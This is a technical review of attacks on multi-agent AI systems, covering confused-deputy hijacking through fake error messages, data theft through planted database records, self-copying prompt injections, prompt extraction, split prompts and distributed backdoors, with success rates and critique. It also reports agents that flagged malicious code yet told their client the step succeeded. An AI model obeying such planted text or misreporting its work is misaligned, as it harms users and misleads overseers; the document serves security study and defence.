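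## When agents trust what other agents tell them

After choosing a remote agent, the client must decide what to do with its reply. In the travel assistant, the hotel agent might return three hotels, or it might report that the booking site needs the customer's loyalty number. The second reply gives the client's model a reason to call the account agent. If the hotel agent asked for the number because of an instruction injected through a guest review, whoever wrote the review has triggered a lookup they had no right to make.

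### The confused deputy

Security engineers would call the client in this example a confused deputy, meaning an honest program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing records file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it destroyed the records.

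The compiler received the file name in a fixed place, but a client agent receives prose and has to work out from it both the answer and what to do next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call these two kinds of content data and metadata. The list of hotels is data, while an error message or a progress report is metadata, which the client uses to choose its next step. For example, if the hotel agent reports that a website is down, a useful client tries another site.

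Anyone who can get text to the hotel agent can therefore fake an error message. If the agent passes it on, the client may treat it as the hotel agent's own status report. Triedman and colleagues call the result control-flow hijacking, meaning that the system invokes agents or tools that the user's request did not require.

### A false error that gets code run

In the simplest version of the attack, a user asks to see the contents of a file, and the client sends the job to an agent that reads files. The file contains a fake security error, according to which the only way to view the file is to run it as a Python script. Malicious code follows the error. The file agent returns all of this text. The client's model interprets it as a failed attempt to read the file, with a suggested fix, and has the agent that runs code run the file. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection through which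 the attacker can type commands on the machine.

In the main test, a web page led the system to download a second file, which in most set-ups contained the false error. Triedman and colleagues tried three error messages and two wordings of the user's request, ten times each, on five set-ups from three open-source frameworks. They changed the code-running agent so that it recorded the attempt without running the attacker's code. The table shows how often each attack led to such an attempt.

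| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

The reported averages range from 45% to 64%. Three injection texts from earlier research succeeded in 0% to 1% of trials on the set-ups for which Triedman and colleagues report a figure. Newer models have replaced all four models, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

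The averages given for AutoGen don't match the rows, which average 67%, 70% and 77%. Those are the averages the paper gives for attacks from a local file, while the local-file results average 58%, 64% and 58%. The two sets appear to be swapped. If so, the attack did better than the paper's summary indicates, with averages of up to 77%.

The effect of the false error is clearest in GPT-4o. When users directly asked systems built on GPT-4o to run malicious code, they never ran it, and they refused outright in 72% of trials. With the false error, they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials. The Gemini models ran it about 40% of the time on a direct request, so their results are weaker evidence of deception's effect.

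A false error planted in a web page is an indirect prompt injection, so Triedman and colleagues' claim that this is a new and distinct kind of attack seems too strong. In their tests, a plausible error message worked far better than three older injection texts. They didn't compare a group of agents with a single agent that had the same tools, so the paper doesn't show that groups are easier to attack. The method of delivery also made a large difference. When a single web page held both the message and the code, the attack's average success rate against AutoGen was only about 20%.

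The Round-Robin result also complicates the explanation. Agents there take turns in a fixed order, so no client decides which agent to call next. The code-running agent gets its turn anyway and reads part of what the others have written. A false error can therefore work because the agent that acts on it trusts it, even when the error can't change which agent goes next.

Stealing data takes an attacker more steps than running code. On Crew AI with GPT-4o throughout, the web page opened a reverse shell in 62% of trials and got the system to collect and send out a user's personal details in 27%.

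### When one agent refuses

Some systems completed the attack even after one of their agents objected. In one Crew AI run, the code-running agent noted that running an unknown script could be a security risk, so it wrote and ran a harmless stand-in that printed a greeting. The greeting wasn't what the user had asked for, so the system read the real file again and got the same false error. This time the client ordered the agent to run the file.

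In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own reverse shell, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the client. The client then told it to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so these cases show only that it can. It happens because clients are useful largely for recovering from failures, and a refusal looks like another failure to work around. A refusal protects the user only if the client receives the reason for it and stops the whole job. In the runs with inline warnings, the client instead received a report of success.

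Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* reproduces the attack with different software, Google's Agent Development Kit. Here, a malicious page makes the web-browsing agent pass work directly to the code-running agent, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the client. The demonstration includes several malicious pages of varying subtlety but no success rates.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running a company's internal services, had a related weakness in its Now Assist agents, which can find and call one another. AppOmni, a security company, found that an attacker could exploit this with planted text to trigger unauthorised actions, even with protection features switched on. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could copy company data, change records and gain higher privileges. Aaron Costello, who led the work, described this as expected behaviour under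 certain default settings. One default puts agents into the same team, where they can recruit each other. An administrator who knows about the grouping can separate them.

### One planted record and three agents

Many companies would use a client agent mostly to look things up. Naik and colleagues tested an attack they call OMNI-LEAK, which aims to steal data from such a system. The client agent directs a database agent and an email agent. The database has a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission. An attacker without permission can't get the numbers by asking for them, because the agent can't see that the table exists when it is working for that user.

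The attacker writes an injection into the public table, in a field meant for a department's name. When a user who is allowed to see the social security numbers asks which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the injection along with the answer and fetches the numbers. Its reply to the client contains the numbers and an instruction to send them to what looks like an audit address. The client passes this to the email agent, which sends the message.

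The access control worked throughout. Each query ran on behalf of a user authorized to make it, and the email agent was allowed to send email. Only the purpose of these actions was wrong, and permission checks don't test for that. How the injection gets into the table depends on the company. A junior employee might be able to edit the table, or software might automatically file a customer's complaint there.

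Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts using three tactics: claiming that a request can't proceed until the numbers have been sent, citing audit rules, and demanding a fixed output format. One text combines all three. Each text has one version for an attacker who knows the database's layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. The researchers tested every version with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, repeating each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs on each of five models. A run counts as a success only if the right numbers arrive at the attacker's address. The table gives the expected number of user queries per leak (runs divided by successes), with ranges covering the three database sizes.

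| Model in every agent | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 1 leak in 1,500 runs | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

A few of these figures differ in the paper's appendix. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's figure is 13 there instead of 9. All five models date from 2025 and have newer successors.

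The table averages over all ten texts, so an attacker using an effective one would succeed more often. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the texts that cited audit rules produced a leak every three to five queries. Against GPT-4.1, texts that demanded a fixed format almost never worked. Hiding the database layout reduced leaks somewhat, especially with GPT-4.1, but it wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in this set-up and often described the injection as suspicious. It did much worse when Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the goal. The new injection, otherwise worded almost identically, told the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. This worked about once every 9 to 12 queries when the attacker knew the layout, and between once in 78 and once in 500 otherwise. Naik and colleagues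 suspect that the model had learned to recognise phishing, of which a suspicious email address is a common sign, but they didn't test this.

The model's resistance also depended on which models ran the other agents. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the client and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, a leak took only 6 to 16 queries, not much better than with GPT-4.1-mini throughout. The weaker database agent had reworded the injection and obscured its purpose, so the client saw nothing that looked like an attack. This is boundary laundering, in which untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction as one agent passes it to another. With the roles reversed, four of the six test conditions produced no leak, and the other two needed 84 and 250 queries.

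In this system, the model that first read the planted text mattered more than the model in charge. This is a problem for client developers, who can choose a strong model for the client but not for another company's remote agent, which reads the web pages and records.

Naik and colleagues also tested the copying attack on a database agent alone and on the same agent behind a client, a comparison missing from the work on false errors. When the attacker didn't know the database layout, GPT-4.1 leaked once per 167 to 250 queries alone and once per 42 to 63 behind a client. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat safer behind a client on the larger databases. Testing only the single agent would therefore have underestimated the risk for GPT-4.1 behind a client and overestimated it for Gemini on those larger databases.

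### What one leak in 500 queries means

Naik and colleagues warn that a low success rate can mislead. In a company of 100 people, they write, a rate of one in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days. This assumes that each person makes one query a day, which gives 500 queries in five days and one expected leak. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in that time is

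$$1 - \left(\tfrac{499}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 63\%.$$

The chance of a leak is about 18% after the first day and 95% after 15 days. A single leaked email contains every social security number in the table, up to 100 in the largest test database.

The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every query by every employee. The attack works only if a user with access to the private table makes a query that leads the agent to read the planted record. The test questions were all about departments, the field that held the injection. Suppose only ten of the 100 employees have access, and one in five of their queries makes the agent read that record. The company then has two relevant queries a day, and the expected wait for a leak is 250 days. At GPT-4.1-mini's rate of about one in seven, the wait would still be less than four days.

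Queries may not be independent either. One injection text might never work on a given model, however many people trigger it, while another works often. The average success rate is the rate for an attacker who picks a text at random.

Someone may also notice the injection before the attack succeeds. Systems built on GPT-4.1 answered the user's question correctly in 92% to 100% of runs without an injection in the database, and in 62% to 78% with one. An employee who asks for a list of departments and gets a strange answer about audits may report it, and an administrator can then delete the injected record. But the employee might also ask again, which gives the attack another chance to work.

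### Requests from a peer

In OMNI-LEAK, the client obeyed a reply from an agent below it. An agent can also receive a harmful request from the agent that calls it. *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful command from a user or a document will carry it out when a peer agent sends it.

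They built agents with access to a terminal and told them to work "efficiently and securely". The harmful command installed malware that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The command reached the agent through the user's message, through hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or through another agent. They tried six malicious prompts for each route, combining two messages with three ways of packing the malware. A model counts as vulnerable to a route if it ran the malware for at least one of the six prompts. The last column, calculated from the detailed results, gives the share of all model and prompt combinations in which the attack worked.

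| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
| Document | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 | about 81% |

The 18 models were current in mid-2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lupinacci and colleagues stress that models which resist a direct command will run the same command when a peer agent requests it, but their results support this for only a few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the commands in every document but obeyed a peer, and of these only Llama 4 also refused the user every time. Most of the other models obeyed commands from any source if the request was made in the right way.

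The difference is larger for some of the careful models. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six prompts when they came from a user, one when they came from a document and five when they came from a peer. Llama 4 ran it for none of the prompts from a user or a document, but for four from a peer. Averages over all 18 models obscure this difference because many of the models already showed little resistance to prompts from users or documents. One DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern, running the malware for six prompts from a user and four from a peer.

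An earlier version of the paper, which tested 17 models with fewer prompts, reported much lower rates: 41% for users, 53% for documents and 82% for peers. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one Qwen model refused the peer's request in that version, but all three complied once the researchers tried more wordings. The number of models found vulnerable depends heavily on how many wordings the attacker tries.

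Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. That may be right, but their results have at least two other possible explanations. The agent that received the peer's request had instructions saying that other agents would call it to carry out operations, so by obeying it was partly following its developer's instructions. The first agent may also have passed on only the command, leaving out the most suspicious parts of the original messages, such as digits in place of letters or an order to ignore everything the model knew. A better test would send identical text to the same agent and change only the stated sender.

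In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the experimenter sets trust through a coefficient for how readily one agent accepts another's claims. Across 1,488 interaction chains, higher trust was associated with higher risk. Trust also speeds up coordination, so a developer can't simply set it to zero.

The called agent's tools also affect whether an attack succeeds. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but gave the agents only a tool for ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. Commands from users and documents still worked, because the models passed the tool an address followed by a semicolon and the malicious command. The request from a peer failed on all three models because the called agent used only the address. When the tool was a file-search program with an option to run other commands,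 the peer's request worked on all three again.

### What a hijacked or compromised agent can tell the client

In these experiments, the file agent that returned a false error and the database agent that fetched the private numbers had clean templates and unaltered models, and their owners meant no harm. The content these agents read hijacked them. A compromised agent is one whose template, code or model the attacker has already altered, and it has more freedom in what it reports than a hijacked agent.

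Depending on its model, a hijacked agent may repeat the planted text word for word, which gives the client a chance to recognise it. It may instead restate the text, as GPT-4.1-mini did, or warn about it, as Claude Sonnet 4 often did. The attacker wrote the text in advance and can't adjust it when the client asks a follow-up question. If the next request doesn't lead the agent to the same page or record, the agent will normally answer honestly.

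Memory can remove that last limit. In another of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, a web page gets the browsing agent to save a false user preference for sending any code it finds on a website to the code-running agent without asking. When the user later opens an unrelated page about birds, the agent follows the saved instruction. The software adds saved preferences to what the model reads, so the effect is much like that of a hidden template, even though nobody has changed the agent's template.

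A compromised agent can lie in every reply. An attacker who uses a hidden template still relies on the model to obey it, but a hostile provider can write the reply itself. Because the provider has read the segment, it can send a false error that names the right hotel and booking site. In A2A, the provider also controls the state of the task. It can mark the task as waiting for more input, ask for the loyalty number, and ask again in other words if the client declines. It can also claim to have checked a document and found nothing harmful. Trail of Bits warns that manipulated agents can lie about their security status too, so a client can't rely on such a report, whether the agent has a hidden template or a hostile provider.

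The results of the three main experiments suggest that a compromised agent would succeed at least as often as the attacks they tested, although none of them measured one. In the false-error attack, some trials must have failed because the first agent never passed the message on. An attacker who runs the first agent would avoid those failures. In the peer test, one of the six prompts worked on all 18 models, and a compromised agent could send the most effective wording every time.

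The client usually can't tell whether a hotel agent has been hijacked or its provider is hostile, because both can send the same false error message. If the agent was hijacked, removing the planted review ends the attack. If the provider is hostile, the attack continues until the client stops using that provider.

Newer models still act on bad replies, even when they have reason to doubt them. When another agent contradicted the compromised one in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol still took the compromised agent's advice or let it act in 49% of cases in one program and 55% in another. Across all models, the compromised agent got to check its own work in 3,712 runs, or about 13%.

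Clients often have no second agent's reply to compare with the first. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that when a client accepts any single reply without checking it, whoever controls one agent controls the result, because models write wrong answers as confidently as right ones. It reports this pattern in 78 recorded runs, or 53% of those it examined. In the example it gives, however, no remote agent deceived the client. The client planned four searches, ran none of them, and answered from what it claimed to know from the literature. The 53% therefore probably overstates how often a single false reply would have decided the outcome.

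## Attacks that spread through or are divided among several agents

A single false reply is enough for an attacker if the agent that receives it has the right tools, but often that agent lacks them. For example, a hotel agent that reads guest reviews may be unable to look up rewards balances, and the account agent that can look them up never reads reviews. An attacker who wants to use a review to get at the balances has to get an instruction passed from the hotel agent to the account agent. Other attackers divide an attack into parts so that no single agent or filter reads enough to recognise it.

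### Instructions that agents copy

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, wrote a prompt that each agent copies into its output for the next one to read. The prompt tells each agent to drop its original instructions and repeat the whole prompt. It also assigns tasks by role, so the same text gives a database agent and a coding agent different jobs, and it includes a data field that agents fill in as they pass the prompt on.

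In the paper's data theft example, a malicious prompt on a web page hijacks the agent that reads it. That agent passes the prompt to a database agent, which adds private records to the prompt's data field. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the records to the attacker. Each agent uses only tools it already had. If the aim is to show the user a malicious link, the last agent doesn't copy the prompt into its output, so the user never sees it.

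Lee and Tiwari tested a self-copying attack on simulated chains of agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared it with a simpler text that only told the first agent to repeat an order to the second. For attacks other than data theft, they used 360 pairs of user request and attack text. In these attacks, when all agents shared the full message history, the self-copying version usually did better, with a success rate about 14% higher on GPT-4o and roughly three times as high on GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, and the simpler one rarely got past the second agent.

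Data theft was an exception, as the simpler text did better by 8.48% on average when more than three agents shared a message history. Copying a long prompt exactly is an extra task that an agent can get wrong, and it helps the attacker little when later agents can already read the earlier messages.

In Lee and Tiwari's breakdown of failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the prompt in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. GPT-3.5 more often stopped the attack by accident, for example by copying the prompt incompletely or producing an error. However, GPT-4o was more dangerous once compromised. Both models are now old. A newer model is likely to be harder to hijack, but it will probably copy the prompt more accurately if an attack succeeds.

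Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs. The prompt started in one hijacked agent and reached every agent by turn 4.7 in the town of 10 and by about turn 11 in the town of 50. They conclude that the prompt spreads more efficiently in larger groups, but doubling alone would make the number of turns grow more slowly than the number of agents. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of hijacked agents can at most double, so reaching 10 agents takes at least four turns and reaching 50 takes at least six.

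The spread in the town also depended on a weakness in the agents' memory. Before speaking, each agent retrieved the three memories with the best scores for importance, relevance and recency. A model assigned the importance scores, and Lee and Tiwari wrote their prompt to get a high one. Without that manipulation, the number of hijacked agents soon fell to zero.

### How reach falls with distance

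Suppose each agent in a chain passes the instruction on intact 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it survives five hops is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%,$$

and for ten hops it is 11%. To have an even chance over five hops, the attacker needs a success rate of 87% at each one.

The travel assistant's agents are connected in a star, so the paths between them are short, but every message between two remote agents passes through the client. For a planted review to cause a rewards lookup, the hotel agent has to repeat the instruction, the client has to forward it and the account agent has to obey it. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, the lookup happens 51% of the time. The review also stays on its page, so the attack has another chance to succeed each time an agent reads it.

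This arithmetic doesn't apply when agents share their history. If all five agents read the original text and each obeys it 80% of the time, the fifth agent obeys it 80% of the time whatever the other four did. A developer who gives every agent the full conversation, perhaps to avoid misunderstandings, removes the protection that comes from the text having to pass through each agent in turn.

### Extracting a system's prompts and structure

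Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used self-copying text to steal the design of a system. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can send a request to the first agent and read the last agent's output. The attacker tries to learn how many agents there are, how they are linked, and each agent's prompts, task instructions and tools. A competitor could use this information to copy the product.

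An agent may reveal its prompt to the next agent without the user ever seeing it, because later agents normally remove anything that doesn't belong in the answer. The attacker's query therefore has three parts: an order to reveal the prompt, an order to pass the query on with whatever it has collected, and text that keeps each reply in its expected format. Wang and colleagues write the chance of extracting one agent's secret as

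$$P_{\text{extract}} = P_{\text{reach}} \times P_{\text{leak}} \times P_{\text{retain}},$$

the probabilities that the query reaches that agent, that the agent reveals the secret, and that the secret survives to the final output.

To get any one agent's prompt from a chain of five, an attacker needs each agent to cooperate once. For example, if the attacker wants the second agent's prompt, the first agent must pass on the query, the second must answer it, and the last three must keep the answer in their output. If each agent cooperates 80% of the time, the attack would again succeed 33% of the time.

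Wang and colleagues report much higher success rates. On 810 synthetic applications covering 30 kinds of task, they extracted system prompts and task instructions with an average success rate of 87%, and the system's architecture with an average of 92% in most cases. In a chain of five agents, an 87% success rate would require each agent to cooperate about 97% of the time. They also extracted designs from applications on two real platforms, Coze and CrewAI.

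A client could in principle use the same kind of query to ask a remote agent for its template, including any hidden one. But the attacker who wrote the hidden template could include an instruction to conceal it, and a hostile provider could return a false template.

### How topology affects reach

An attacker who knows the structure of a system can plan a route through it. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) do this in stages in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (first titled *Tipping the Dominos*). The attacker first sends the system an ordinary task with a survey attached, telling every agent to add its name, role and instructions and forward the survey. A separate model combines the answers from several attempts into a map. In tests on three frameworks running GPT-4o, the maps matched the real agents and links with an average F1 score of 0.94 out of 1.

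The attacker then picks an agent that reads outside content, another with powerful tools, and a path between the two. The planted text has one layer for each agent on the path, written to suit that agent's role. The attacker can encode the inner layers so that agents along the way don't paraphrase them. In one example, a browsing agent reads what looks like a legitimate subtask and reports it to a supervisor. The supervisor passes it to a planner, and the planner tells a file agent to delete a system file.

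Liang and colleagues tested the full attack on five topologies, with three frameworks and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). They classify the attacker's goals as orthogonal (unrelated to the user's task) or harmful. The table gives averages calculated from their detailed results.

| Topology | Orthogonal goals | Harmful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% |
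| Ring | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% |

Nearly all the underlying rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts for each combination. If so, the gap between the star and the mesh is too large to be chance, but the gap between the chain and the mesh could be due to chance. The model mattered slightly more than the topology. Across all topologies and goals, the attack succeeded 50% of the time on GPT-4o and 66% on Claude 3.7.

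Distance alone doesn't explain this order. In a full mesh, every agent has a direct link to every other, so the planted text needs only one hop, yet the mesh was the hardest to attack. Liang and colleagues' model of how contamination spreads suggests a reason. It gives each agent $i$ a contamination level $T_i$ between 0 and 1 and updates it in rounds:

$$I_i(t) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} T_j(t-1)\right)^{p}, \qquad T_i(t) = T_i(t-1) + \bigl(1 - T_i(t-1)\bigr)\,I_i(t).$$

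$N_i$ is the set of agents that send text to agent $i$, and the exponent $p$, which is greater than 1, reduces the effect of low contamination levels. With $p = 1.4$, an agent that receives text only from one fully contaminated agent rises to level 1 in a single round. If it receives text from four agents and only one is contaminated, it rises to $0.25^{1.4}$, or about 0.14. In this model, honest messages dilute the attacker's message in a mesh.

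The model fits chains less well. In a one-way chain, every agent has a single sender, so the formula predicts full contamination however long the chain is, but in the tests chains were among the harder systems to attack. The planned routes are also questionable. The attacker scores a path by adding up the contamination of its agents, with a discount for distance. This tends to favour long paths, even though each added agent lowers the chance of getting through all of them. In a ten-agent example, the path with the best score goes through seven agents.

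The results also suggest that the agent that first read the planted content stopped more attacks than all the agents after it combined. Averaged over all configurations, this first agent passed the attacker's instruction on in about 76% of attempts, and the whole attack succeeded in about 58%. Once the first agent had passed the instruction on, the rest of the system therefore carried it out roughly three times in four, and this fraction was nearly the same for all three models. Over three further hops, that would mean a success rate of about 91% per hop.

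Liang and colleagues also say that two earlier attacks, which succeeded against single agents in 37% to 77% of cases, never worked on multi-agent systems. But the attacks on single agents only had to make them click on a malicious pop-up or give a wrong answer, while those on multi-agent systems had to make them do something harmful, such as delete a file. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether adding agents makes a system safer. In a further test on two published applications, one for research and one for stock trading, the layered attack succeeded in 85% of cases across 20 scenarios.

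### Protocol pivoting

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin looked for this kind of spread in systems that companies and governments use. He calls it protocol pivoting, which the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines as entering through one protocol and exploiting the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another. For example, an attacker might hijack an agent through an MCP tool, then use that agent's standing with other agents to assign them work through A2A. An attacker could also impersonate an agent in A2A to reach MCP tools.

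In June, Syed (2026) described one such attack in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an Internet-Draft (a working document for internet standards). An agent reads an injected instruction and calls an MCP tool against an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which trusts it and negotiates with an outside company under the first agent's identity.

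iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that by October he had demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, the database company Weaviate, a French government digital service and the US federal government. According to Infobae, the work took five months.

The best-documented flaw is in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with finding it and rates its severity at 8.0 out of 10. The toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led. An attacker or a malicious prompt could supply a path that redirected the toolbox to an address inside the company's network that the attacker couldn't reach directly. On some cloud machines, a request to such an address returns login credentials.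 The record, last updated on 31 July, lists no known exploitation. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) gives Google's score but none from NIST.

The flaw in Rapid7's tool is much less severe, with a score of 2.7. The tool downloads a company's data about weaknesses in its own computers and lets an agent search it, according to Anthropic's *Rapid7 Bulk Export*. An attacker could use that data, but the flaw only let an attacker insert text into a query, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*. Google fixed the flaw in its toolbox with version 1.5.0, and Rapid7 fixed its own in September.

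According to iXBT, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. The attack in the draft does begin with an injected instruction, but its later steps are a confused deputy problem, which Triedman and colleagues had already demonstrated within a single framework.

The public record of the Google flaw also supports him more than it supports the new name. It describes one server that followed a redirect, with no second agent involved. Checking the destination address fixes the flaw regardless of who sent the request. The draft's detection results came from test servers that Mohiuddin set up, and it leaves validation on production systems for later. The term may still be useful to someone reviewing a system that uses both protocols. If one team checks the permissions of the MCP tools and another checks A2A delegation,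 neither may notice that an agent with few tools can give orders to an agent with many.

### Prompts and backdoors in pieces

When an attack copies an instruction from agent to agent, every message contains the whole attack, and a guard model could find it there. *Agents Under Siege* (2025) describes an attack that instead splits a harmful prompt into pieces, which travel along different links and recombine at the target agent.

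One attack splits a prompt among several links between agents and treats the choice of links as a flow problem, like moving goods through a road network. Each link can carry a limited number of tokens and has some risk of detection. The attacker wants to deliver the whole prompt at the lowest total risk. Suppose a 90-token prompt has to reach the account agent. The direct link carries 40 tokens and has a guard model, while two unguarded routes through other agents carry 50 and 30 tokens. The lowest-risk plan sends 80 tokens by the unguarded routes and only ten past the guard, which would then have little evidence of an attack.

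The pieces may arrive in any order because some links are slower than others. Four pieces can arrive in 24 orders, and a prompt that works in only one of them would usually fail, so the attacker optimises the wording to work across orders. In tests on models including Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the attack was up to seven times as successful as conventional ones, and versions of Llama Guard and PromptGuard failed to stop it. The sevenfold figure is a maximum, and the success rate could still be low, so it is a poor guide to the typical risk.

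To plan the flow, the attacker must know how much each link can carry and where the guards are. Wang et al. and Liang et al. showed that a user can often recover the links, but finding the guards is a separate problem. In the travel assistant's star network, the attacker would also have few routes to choose from, since everything sent to the account agent goes through the client.

The pieces can also be code. *Collaborative Shadows* hides them in the tools of several agents. When the agents work together in a particular order, the pieces combine into a backdoor that can, for example, send out private data. A developer who tested each tool separately would find nothing wrong. The attack succeeded in more than 95% of tests without making the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

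Unlike the conjunctive attack, which needs two parts to meet at one agent, this one needs several agents to take part in the right sequence. That is easy to arrange in a fixed workflow from one supplier but harder when a client picks a provider for each segment. If the backdoor needs three agents and the attacker's version of each has an independent 50% chance of being chosen, all three take part in only 12.5% of requests.

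Separate decisions can combine in the same way even when no component is malicious. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on coding agents in the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one pattern, a stranger submits a code change with a neatly written bug report that contains a few shell commands. The agent extracts the commands, one check approves them because they look safe, and the agent posts their output on the public page, as it does by default. If the output contains a secret, the stranger can read it.

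Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets in this way. The company fixed each flaw and paid Meged for finding it, but he kept finding other routes. The last one needed no connection to an attacker's server and wrote no files or logs. Google's tool had a more ordinary fault, which was that it didn't enforce a restriction the operator had set. The advisory for that fault has the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's tool, a later stage of a workflow could treat files left by an earlier stage as trusted. The workflow was built around a coding agent, and ordinary code handled the approvals and file access. A client that combines agents from several companies has more such handovers, and no single company can see them all.

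### Harmful tasks split among safe models

A malicious user can also split a harmful task among models without hijacking any of them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a common situation in which a strong model can do the task but refuses, while a weak model complies but lacks the ability. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless parts to the strong model and the easy, harmful parts to the weak one.

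One way to divide a harmful task between models is for a person to find a natural split. For example, to make an explicit image of a real person, one could get a strong image model to produce an innocent picture and a weaker one to edit it. Another way is for the weak model to write harmless questions related to the task and the strong model to answer them. The weak model then uses the answers as worked examples. In tests of these methods, combinations of models produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either model did alone.

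This undermines the practice of testing each model separately and calling the system safe if they all pass. Some harmful tasks remain hard, however. If the difficult part is itself recognisably harmful, the strong model can refuse it, and the weak model can't do it.

A client agent routinely divides requests among other agents, so it may split up a harmful request without the attacker having to. For example, a user who wants to stalk someone might ask the travel assistant when a certain flight lands, which hotels are near a certain office, and whether a named guest's loyalty account shows a stay this week. The flight and hotel agents receive ordinary questions. The account agent receives a suspicious one, but without the questions about the flight and the office, it looks more like a customer service query than stalking.

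The client sees the whole request and could refuse it. But an attacker can run their own client and call other companies' remote agents through A2A, in which case only the attacker sees the whole request.

### What splitting costs in privacy and judgement

Splitting a request among remote agents gives the user some privacy, but it also makes each agent less able to judge what it is doing. If the account agent receives an instruction to look up a balance, it can't tell whether the instruction came from the user or from a guest review. The client could send it the full request to compare, but then the account agent's provider would learn the user's travel dates and destination. A short statement of purpose would reveal less, but a hijacked client could send a false one.

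The same trade-off affects conversations between agents. Showing each agent only part of the message history made Lee and Tiwari's self-copying prompt less successful. But an agent that has less of the history is also less able to detect that an instruction is unrelated to what the user wanted.

Dividing sensitive information among agents protects privacy only if the pieces stay separate. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied agents that each hold different information. An adversary asks several of them harmless-looking questions and combines the answers to infer something sensitive, which they call compositional privacy leakage. Asking the agents to reason step by step before answering blocked only about 39% of the sensitive combinations. Asking them to consider what the questioner might be trying to infer blocked up to 97%, but it also made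 them refuse harmless requests more often.

Letting agents vote on whether to answer, using a shared record of what they had already revealed, best balanced blocking leaks with fulfilling harmless requests. It scored 79.8% on a measure that counts both. This is practical inside one company, but across companies the hotel, flight and account agents would have to share what they know about a customer, which would combine the information that had been divided among them.

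Providers who collude can also combine what they know without asking any questions. Suppose the client handles 10,000 requests a day, spread evenly at random, and sends out all the segments of a request at once. The hotel provider and the account provider compare their logs and match entries that arrived within a second of each other. On average, 0.23 other requests fall within that window, so the match is unique about 79% of the time. The account provider knows the customer's name and the hotel provider knows the city and dates, so a unique match links the name to the trip.

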